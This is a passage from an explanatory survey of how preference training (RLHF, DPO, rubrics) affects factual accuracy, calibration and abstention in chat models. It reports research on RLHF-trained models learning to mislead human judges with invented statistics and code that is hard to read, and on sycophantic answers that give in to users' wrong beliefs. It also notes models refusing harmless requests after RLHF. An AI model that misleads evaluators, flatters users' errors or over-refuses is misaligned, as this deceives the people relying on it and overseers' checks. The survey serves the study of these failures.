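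Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 because it produced consistent rankings of translation systems while still distinguishing between them. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it doesn't measure harm. In a chat answer, a ratio of 5 to 1 would make five misspellings of "ibuprofen" count as much as one dangerous dose. A developer who wanted the dose to outweigh any plausible number of misspellings would need a much higher ratio, or a rule like Meta's that lets safety override everything else.

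Ki and Carpuat tested whether detailed annotations help a model correct translations. They gave Llama 2 a general request to improve a translation, a score out of 100, or the marked errors with their types and severities. When they only prompted the model, the marked errors helped about as much as the general request, and the score helped least. After fine-tuning, the marked errors helped more than the general request. For English to German, COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 0.69 to 0.79 with marked errors and to 0.74 with general requests. The experiment concerned editing, not RLHF, but it suggests that a model may need training before it can use detailed feedback.

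### Fine-grained feedback

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, brought error marking into RLHF. Their raters read answers of several sentences, along with passages containing the relevant facts, and looked for three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, judged for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable facts, judged for each sentence
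- missing information, judged for the whole answer

The researchers trained separate reward models for relevance, facts and completeness. The relevance and facts models gave a piece of text +1 if it didn't contain that type of error and −1 if it did, while the completeness model scored the whole answer. During reinforcement learning, the researchers multiplied the rewards by 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

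The question in their example is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first says, wrongly, that it takes longer, and then correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. An ordinary reward model scores the whole answer −0.35. The fine-grained models score each sentence +0.3 for relevance, but for factual accuracy they score the first −0.5 and the second +0.5, so the chat model learns which sentence was wrong.

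The experiments used T5-large, a small model by today's standards, and compared fine-grained rewards with ordinary RLHF based on preferences from the same group of raters. On 200 test questions, human evaluators found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained model's answers. They also judged these answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Overall, they preferred the fine-grained model's answers 30.5% of the time and the other model's 24.5%. This lead is modest, but the other model was trained directly on overall preferences.

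Changing the weight for one kind of error also affected the others. When the researchers lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the weight for facts unchanged, the share of sentences that their reward model classified as free of factual errors rose from 76% to 86%. The answers became longer and drew more on the supplied passages. A developer who changes the penalty for rambling may therefore also change the number of false statements.

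The scheme records where an error is but not how serious it is. A false release date and a false dose both score −1. True sentences also earn points, so an answer with one dangerous sentence and five harmless true ones receives −0.5 + 2.5 = +2 for facts.

Equal rewards and penalties also make the model too willing to guess. Suppose it is deciding whether to add a relevant one-clause sentence that has a chance p of being true. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.5(2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above 20%. Even a very large weight for facts would raise this threshold only to nearly 50%. If the model should be more confident than that before it states a dose, the penalty for a false sentence has to be larger than the reward for a true one.

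### Weighted rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, uses rubrics to test models on 5,000 health conversations. The 262 doctors who worked on it wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total divided by the highest total possible.

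A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the daily limit as 1,200 milligrams | 7 |
| Advises taking it with food | 2 |
| Says it went on sale in 1969 | 1 |
| States a limit high enough to cause harm | −10 |

An answer that gives the right dose and the advice about food but the wrong year scores 9 out of 10. An answer that gives the advice about food and the right year but states a limit of 4,000 milligrams scores 2 + 1 − 10 = −7. It would have scored 3 if it had left out the limit. The scores differ by this much because they reflect the harm each answer could do.

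The points also determine how cautious a model should be. With 7 points for the right limit and −10 for a harmful one, giving a limit raises the expected score only if the model is more than 59% sure of it. To require at least 90% confidence with the same penalty, the author would have to lower the reward for the right limit to about 1 point. The most important fact in the answer would then be worth no more than the year.

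HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use this kind of score as a training reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues did this for medical and scientific questions, using a judge model to check each answer against criteria of different importance. Such rewards are now standard in post-training, as NVIDIA's account of Nemotron 3.5 Super indicates. However, the rubrics don't necessarily weight errors by harm. A rubric can give every item one point, or deduct more for the wrong format than for a false claim.

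### Cost and agreement

Preference strength is the easiest of these judgements to collect because the rater has already compared the answers. But raters agree on it only moderately. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.489 for the original grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. It rose to 0.878 after NVIDIA removed outlying grades, widely split pairs and pairs that averaged out to a tie, but this higher figure measures agreement only among the grades that were kept.

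Wu and colleagues found that their raters agreed more on each type of error than on overall preferences. The raters seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. The error labels were also easier for reward models to learn from. A reward model predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while one trained on overall preferences predicted the raters' choice only 57.2% of the time.

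Raters spent about six minutes and earned $1.65 per question, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers. Wu and colleagues therefore say that the detailed feedback cost no more than the comparisons. Error marking did take about four times as long per answer, but still less than the 15 minutes needed to write a good answer from scratch.

Software can mark errors much more cheaply, but it may not find the same ones. Ki and Carpuat found that an automatic tool's marks overlapped with human annotators' marks in only 33 of 200 sampled English-to-German translations. The annotators may have missed some errors, but a developer couldn't simply replace them with the tool.

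An expert writes a rubric's criteria once for each prompt, and a judge model can then apply them to thousands of answers during training. Error marks apply only to the answer in which the rater made them, so a reward model has to generalise from them to other answers. But the expert writing a rubric must anticipate the mistakes. If the ibuprofen rubric doesn't mention blood thinners, an answer that wrongly calls the combination safe loses no points for it, whereas a rater marking errors in that answer could have noticed the mistake.

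## Measured effects on accuracy and dubious answers

Suppose two chat models each get 60 out of 100 questions right.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers given that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 35 | 5 | 63% |
| Model Y | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show a tie, although Model X gives three and a half times as many false answers. The error rate alone can also mislead. A model that answers two questions correctly and abstains on the other 98 makes no errors, but it answers too few questions to be useful. Accuracy, error and abstention rates add up to 100%, so comparing models requires at least two of the three rates.

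The same problem applies to individual statements in long answers. A biography with 20 true statements and 5 false ones is 80% correct, and so is one with 8 true and 2 false. Training can raise the percentage of correct statements simply by making a model write less.

### InstructGPT on TruthfulQA

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit false answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) based the questions on misconceptions in subjects such as health, law and finance. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, so a model could score 100% for truthfulness by always giving that reply.

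Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, even though the raters who labelled its training data put helpfulness first. Their automatic scores for the largest models separate the three outcomes:

| | False | Truthful but uninformative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49% | 24% | 27% |
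| InstructGPT | 29% | 2% | 69% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative ones. Only the model trained with RLHF was both more truthful and much more informative.

The automatic scores made InstructGPT look better than it was. They came from versions of GPT-3 trained to imitate human judgements of earlier models' answers. In a 2022 post, Evans, Lin and Hilton explain that the earlier answers that contained caveats tended to be true, so InstructGPT's frequent hedging probably raised its truthfulness score. Its long answers also mentioned concrete claims without necessarily asserting them, which could raise its informativeness score. Some of the hedges were false. For example, InstructGPT might say that a question was hard to settle because it depended on several factors, when those factors didn't make it hard.

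When Evans and colleagues had people judge a random subset of the answers, InstructGPT scored lower than in OpenAI's original paper. Ouyang and colleagues thank two members of Evans's group for pointing out the problem. When discussing their own human evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant", much more modest than the near tripling in the table.

The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet raters preferred its answers to those of the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Raters' overall preference was evidently a poor guide to a model's performance on this test.

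The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. In one version trained with the same reward model as InstructGPT, this cut false answers from 25% to 6%, but truthful and informative answers also fell, from 75% to 59%. InstructGPT itself gave more false answers with the instruction (39%) than without it (29%). These scores are also automatic, so the exact figures are doubtful, but they suggest that models trained on the same preference labels can differ greatly in when they abstain.

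### Made-up content and false premises

OpenAI also looked at closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Raters found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

Raters can check a summary against its source without any research, so they probably missed fewer errors here than they would in answers about the wider world. But the result doesn't show how often InstructGPT was wrong about facts outside the text. Summaries, extraction and questions about a passage were only about 9% of the prompts for the reward model. Raters also marked each answer only yes or no, so an answer with one invented detail got the same mark as an answer with ten.

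InstructGPT still produced dubious answers when a prompt contained a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it responded that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including one from "some experts" that a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. The answer was hedged throughout but did not reject the absurd premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such prompts for the model to learn to challenge their premises.

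### Losses on reading tests

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some tasks that raters' comparisons hardly covered. SQuADv2 contains questions about short passages, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply "Not in background" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. DROP questions require some reasoning about a passage, such as working out which age group is the second largest. Both use F1 scores, where higher is better.

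| Largest models | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no worked examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls such losses an "alignment tax". To reduce them, the company mixed text from GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement-learning stage. This adds a term to the quantity that the model maximizes:

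γ × (average log-probability of the pretraining text).

With γ at 27.8, the model's reward falls if it becomes worse at predicting ordinary text. In a test on the smallest model, instead making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not undo the performance losses.

The extra text fully restored the SQuADv2 score when the prompt included worked examples, but only partly when it didn't. On DROP without examples, it recovered very little of the loss. Most of that loss was already present in the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the raters' rankings probably weren't the main cause. This comparison doesn't exactly separate the effect of the rankings from that of supervised fine-tuning, because the RLHF models started from a slightly different supervised model.

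### Calibration before and after preference training

A model is calibrated if the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are right.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's calibration worsened after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues reprinted these results. OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

Truthfulness, by contrast, improved after RLHF. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version was much better. OpenAI had not checked whether any TruthfulQA questions were in the RLHF data. The formula for the ideal trained model shows how calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores A higher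 by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, which is a probability of 92%. The model still favours A and is still right 60% of the time, but it is now badly overconfident.

GPT-4's post-training involved more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) isolates it better by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through DPO was significantly worse calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a "proper" loss, which a model minimizes by giving each outcome its true probability, and DPO does not.

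Developers can repair much of the damage to calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measured an average gap of about 20 percentage points between a DPO model's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule, reduced the gap to 11 points, and further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it to about 2. When the researchers trained only for calibration, the gap almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing, and the model's confidence was similarly low.

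RLHF can also make a model too cautious. The GPT-4 report describes models that refused harmless requests or hedged excessively after RLHF. According to the report, this can happen when the instructions to raters leave too much unspecified. To address it, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify answers against a written rubric and used the result as an additional reward.

### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

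Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tracked right answers, wrong answers and "avoidance" across 32 models. Their study, published in *Nature*, covered ten GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. Some were "raw" models straight from pretraining. The others were "shaped up" by fine-tuning, human feedback or safety measures. All of them attempted five kinds of task:

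- 3,142 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits
- 1,570 anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- 2,341 questions asking for the largest city within a certain distance of another
- about 1,500 multiple-choice science questions, some at graduate level
- 730 practical tasks, such as reformatting data or changing a schedule

The researchers put each question in 15 different ways, which produced about 4.2 million answers for software to score.

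Shaped-up models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a later version of InstructGPT, and wrong answers mostly replaced it. Avoidance rose a little in GPT-3.5 Turbo and then almost vanished in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but to a lesser extent.

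The models did not generally become more cautious as the questions got harder. Even at the easiest level, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found no range of difficulty in which users could count on a model to either answer correctly or decline, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

The main objection is that much of the avoidance that disappeared was raw models rambling or responding to a sum with another sum. Those responses count as avoidance, but the models hadn't identified the questions as ones they couldn't answer. Shaped-up models more often explained that they couldn't answer, which the researchers welcome, but not often enough to prevent an overall fall in avoidance. Users are still worse off when plausible wrong answers replace obvious nonsense, because nonsense is easier to spot.

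One of the study's measures can also make an improvement look like a decline. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of wrong and avoidant answers combined. Suppose an early model gets 20 questions right, gets 40 wrong and avoids 40, while a later one gets 80 right, gets 18 wrong and avoids 2. The later model makes fewer than half as many errors, yet the measure rises from 50% to 90%. This flaw doesn't account for the main result, since wrong answers also increased as a share of all answers.

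Raters' judgements can't explain all of the change. The shaped-up BLOOM models received only supervised training on many tasks, with no training on human preferences. Only three pairs of models, all from Llama 2, allow a comparison of the same pretrained model before and after training that included RLHF, and Meta also used supervised fine-tuning and safety training on those models. Some prompts also discouraged abstention by telling the model to produce only the requested output.

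The *Nature* study's results can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, because the two tests used different kinds of prompts. OpenAI's TruthfulQA prompt began with six worked examples, and with these GPT-3 gave an uninformative but truthful reply only 3% of the time. GPT-3 rarely avoided answering, so most of the improvement had to come from fewer false answers. The *Nature* study used more natural requests, to which raw models often gave no usable answer. Human feedback could therefore reduce errors in the first test while helping to turn non-answers into errors in the second.

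The study covered models from 2020 to 2023 and left out systems that use external tools or extended reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and hand-picked failures can't show whether the error rate changed.

### Preference labels based on facts

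A more direct way to study preference labels is to start from the same model and change what the labels reward. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this with labels that favoured the more accurate answer, whatever its style. The method has four steps:

1. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as a request for a short biography.
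2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into individual claims.
3. Software estimates how likely each claim is to be true.
4. For each pair of answers, the one with the higher average becomes the chosen answer, and the model trains on these labels with DPO.

The researchers tried two ways of estimating truth. One checked each claim against Wikipedia. The other turned the claim into a question, had a language model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. If the model names the same birthplace 19 times out of 20, the claim scores 0.95. The second method needs no reference text, but a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently scores as high as a correct one.

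The training data covered 296 people and 150 medical conditions, with up to about 13,000 pairs of answers for each subject. The tests used different people and conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
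| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Labels from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Labels from model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, training on the Wikipedia labels reduced errors by about half or more and increased the number of correct facts. Training on the confidence labels also reduced errors, but the models produced fewer correct facts. On medical questions, Llama 1, an older model, made slightly more errors after training on the confidence labels.

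Meta's chat version wrote biographies with more correct facts and more errors than the supervised model. Raters who like detailed answers and miss many mistakes could produce this result, but Meta also used different prompts and example answers, so its model differs from the others in much more than the labels. The factual models also had an advantage because they were trained on the same kinds of question as the test.

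The same Wikipedia checker supplied both the labels and the main results, so the model might have learned to score well on the checker without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues had people check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, so most of the improvement measured by the checker was real.

The researchers also trained Meta's finished chat model on the Wikipedia labels. Errors in its biographies fell from 6.4 to 4.1 with no loss of correct facts, but errors in its medical answers hardly changed (5.5 to 5.3). Factual labels can therefore improve on ordinary RLHF, though much less reliably than the first experiment suggests.

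The factual version was more accurate, but GPT-4 judged it less conversational than the supervised version for 78% of a small sample of Llama 1 answers and 66% for Llama 2. A rater comparing two such answers might well prefer the more conversational one. Like the error marks that Wu and colleagues collected, the labels do not record how serious an error is.

### Later work on factual preferences

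*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of factual errors in two stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It found that ordinary post-training often led to more false statements, and that teaching a model unfamiliar facts could encourage it to make things up. This supports Schulman's warning about example answers that contain information the model doesn't have. Adapting both stages to favour accuracy made the answers more factual without making the model worse at following instructions.

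DPO treats the chosen answer as a whole, so even a correct label can reinforce false sentences in that answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by learning only from the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. It's a preference-label version of Wu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence feedback.

An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so the more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that DPO can therefore teach a model to give much shorter answers. The paper's own training set was built from ten sampled answers per prompt and contained 3,700 pairs after prompts with no pair that met its conditions were dropped.

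*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), the clearest recent comparison, tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Standard DPO often made them less factual. The rate of made-up content rose from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2 7B, from 9.8% to 14.2% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 7.2% to 9.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

A version of DPO with a margin for factual accuracy had the opposite effect. The rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3 8B and from 29.0% to 15.4% for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen2.5 14B reached 0.8%. Helpfulness declined slightly for Qwen3 8B, the model with the largest improvement. The paper attributes standard DPO's results to labels that reward fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is plausible, and the success of the factual margin supports it, but raters or AI judges could also have favoured other qualities that go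 with errors, such as detail.

Training a model to have a pleasant manner can reduce its accuracy, even without preference labels. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training them to sound warmer. Error rates rose on all four tests, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, including 8.6 on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. If raters reward warmth, a chat model could become less accurate even if no rater preferred a false statement to a true one.

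### Error rates of finished models

Developers often report factual error rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A lower error rate in a new card can't be credited to raters alone, because the new model usually differs from the old one in size, pretraining data and other kinds of post-training, and may be able to search the web. In the GPT-4 report, an early example, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but the two models differed in pretraining as well as RLHF.

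Size alone can change how often a model abstains. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, so the right response is to say so or abstain. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at abstaining up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version made things up much more often. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 also did worse than the smaller versions. In some cases these large models did worse than the smallest ones.

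Specialised training also had mixed effects in *PhantomBench*. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, was better at abstaining than the original, while specialised versions of Mistral made up more than the models they were based on. When a developer releases a larger model with new specialist training, the error rate could therefore rise or fall even if raters' preferences stay the same.

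Counting serious errors separately would be more useful to someone asking about a drug dose, but such errors are harder to measure because they are rarer. OpenAI had raters mark whether each InstructGPT answer gave harmful advice, but they flagged too few answers for the researchers to find a statistically significant difference between models. By a standard calculation, a developer needs about 80 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in made-up content from 41% to 21%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in dangerous answers from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about 4,700 from each model, and someone qualified has to check them all.

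## Does training on ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

A lower error rate doesn't show how easily people can catch the errors that remain. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 answers, 30 of them obvious and 10 subtle, and training removes 25 of the obvious ones. Raters who catch every obvious error but no subtle ones now miss 10 out of 15 instead of 10 out of 40, although no individual answer has become more misleading. More worryingly, training on ratings may teach a model to present the same mistake in a way that people are more likely to accept.

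### An argument in four premises

The case for expecting this rests on four premises:

1. Raters miss some errors.
2. Which errors they miss depends partly on how the answer is written.
3. The reward model learns to score that way of writing highly.
4. Training makes the chat model write that way more often.

Nobody has to intend the result, and the model needs no aim of deceiving anyone.

There is good evidence that raters miss errors. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, for example, crowd raters missed most of the factual errors. But raters can catch errors when checking is easy, such as when they have a short article next to its summary.

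If raters missed errors at random, their labels would favour correct answers less strongly but wouldn't favour any style, so the missed errors alone wouldn't make answers more convincing. Style does seem to matter, since the same crowd raters missed more errors in assertive answers, although Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference. An error can also be easy to miss because it matches what the user already believes, and endorsing that mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy.

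Reward models favour sycophantic answers to some prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They favoured the corrections on the rest, so they hadn't simply learned to prefer agreement.

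Even if most raters prefer sycophantic answers, the reward model may give those answers lower scores on average. Suppose raters compare ten sycophantic answers with the same correct one. Nine of them win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins 1%. Raters choose the sycophantic answer 54% of the time overall. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the ten answers score about 0.1 lower on average than the correct one, because the absurd answer scores far below it and the other nine score only slightly above it.

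Whether training increases sycophancy depends on the highest-scoring answers as well as the average. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that are sycophantic. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, and M₀ the same average over the correcting answers. In the ideal trained model, the sycophantic share becomes

pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀),

so it rises whenever M₁ is larger than M₀. Suppose p is 50% and every correcting answer scores 0. Of the sycophantic answers, 95% are clumsy and score −0.5, while 5% are unusually persuasive and score +0.5. With a strong KL penalty (β = 10), the sycophantic share falls slightly, to 49%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 88%, and nearly all of those answers are the persuasive kind.

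The effect is smaller if the starting model rarely endorses the false belief. With the same scores and β = 0.1, training raises the share of answers endorsing it from 1% to only 7%. Training may instead favour accuracy if the model can learn to write correct answers that score higher than persuasive wrong ones.

Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect by having a model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model scored endorsement higher and decreased on the others.

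### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem. Each problem had about 34 tests on average.

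The researchers trained the reading model, a version of Llama 2 7B, with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier experiment, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

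For the reading task, 35 judges recruited through Upwork had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 problems without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
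|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so the removal of obvious errors can't explain the increase. The judges' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since reading judges used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programming judges spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

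After RLHF, the reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the judges' own tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

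Some of these changes, such as a more consistent argument, would be welcome in a correct answer. To test whether the flawed rewards caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This supports their explanation, but for the reading task the new reward ignored the quality of the argument. Judges often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, so the comparison doesn't show what an accurate reward for both answer and argument would do.

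### Passages the models never saw

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the code for the reading experiment. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The code also left the passage out of the reward model's input entirely.

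The chat model therefore usually could not work out the answer, and the reward model could not check it. A more persuasive argument was almost the only way to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. (Their appendix describes a training curve that starts at 36% and ends at 70%.) This is strong evidence against treating the original result as typical of RLHF. A competent developer would let a model read the document it is asked about, and the rerun suggests that the model can then earn more reward by answering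 correctly.

In their rerun with Chatbot Arena votes, Chandna and colleagues repeated only the reading task and did no human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong became more convincing. Even if people's acceptance of wrong answers had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from about 24% to 20%.

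The cut passages may not explain the whole difference either. When the researchers restored the cuts but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or instructions must have made some difference. Because accuracy did not fall, the researchers inferred that the model had stopped exploiting the reward, but a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

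The programming experiment had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that judges found hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running real tests. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading results, although the model was trained on two weak tests rather than on human ratings.

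### Whether hurried raters are in the same position

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real human evaluation has the same limits. A rater with a few minutes can't check every claim against a long document, so a reward model trained on that rater's choices may also reward answers that merely sound right.

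This fairly describes some rating work, but a hurried rater can still look up a quotation or skim the relevant page, as the judges in the study's final test could. The people whose verdicts trained one of the reward models had no time limit. They hadn't seen the whole passage either, but they had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply also explains only why the reward model lacked the passage. Rushed raters don't justify hiding most of the passage from the chat model. Hiding it from the chat model matters more, because a model that can work out the right answer can give it instead of persuading raters to accept a wrong one.

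Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper doesn't mention these limits. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the chat model's inputs, so readers could easily take the omission as shorthand.

The reading experiment is best understood as an extreme case. The model usually lacks the information to answer correctly but has to choose an answer anyway, and the reward model can't check it. Something similar happens when someone asks a chat model for an obscure person's birthday and the rater doesn't look it up. The experiment suggests that ratings could teach a model to make its guesses persuasive in such cases, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

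*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results measure the language of the answers, so they don't show how many people believed something false.

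### Sycophancy learned from ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was affected most.

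To find out whether ratings encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

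When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers for these preferences using Claude 2's reward model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also had the reward model pick the best of several answers, and its choices became more truthful when they added a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could evidently identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested, but it gave truth too little weight by default.

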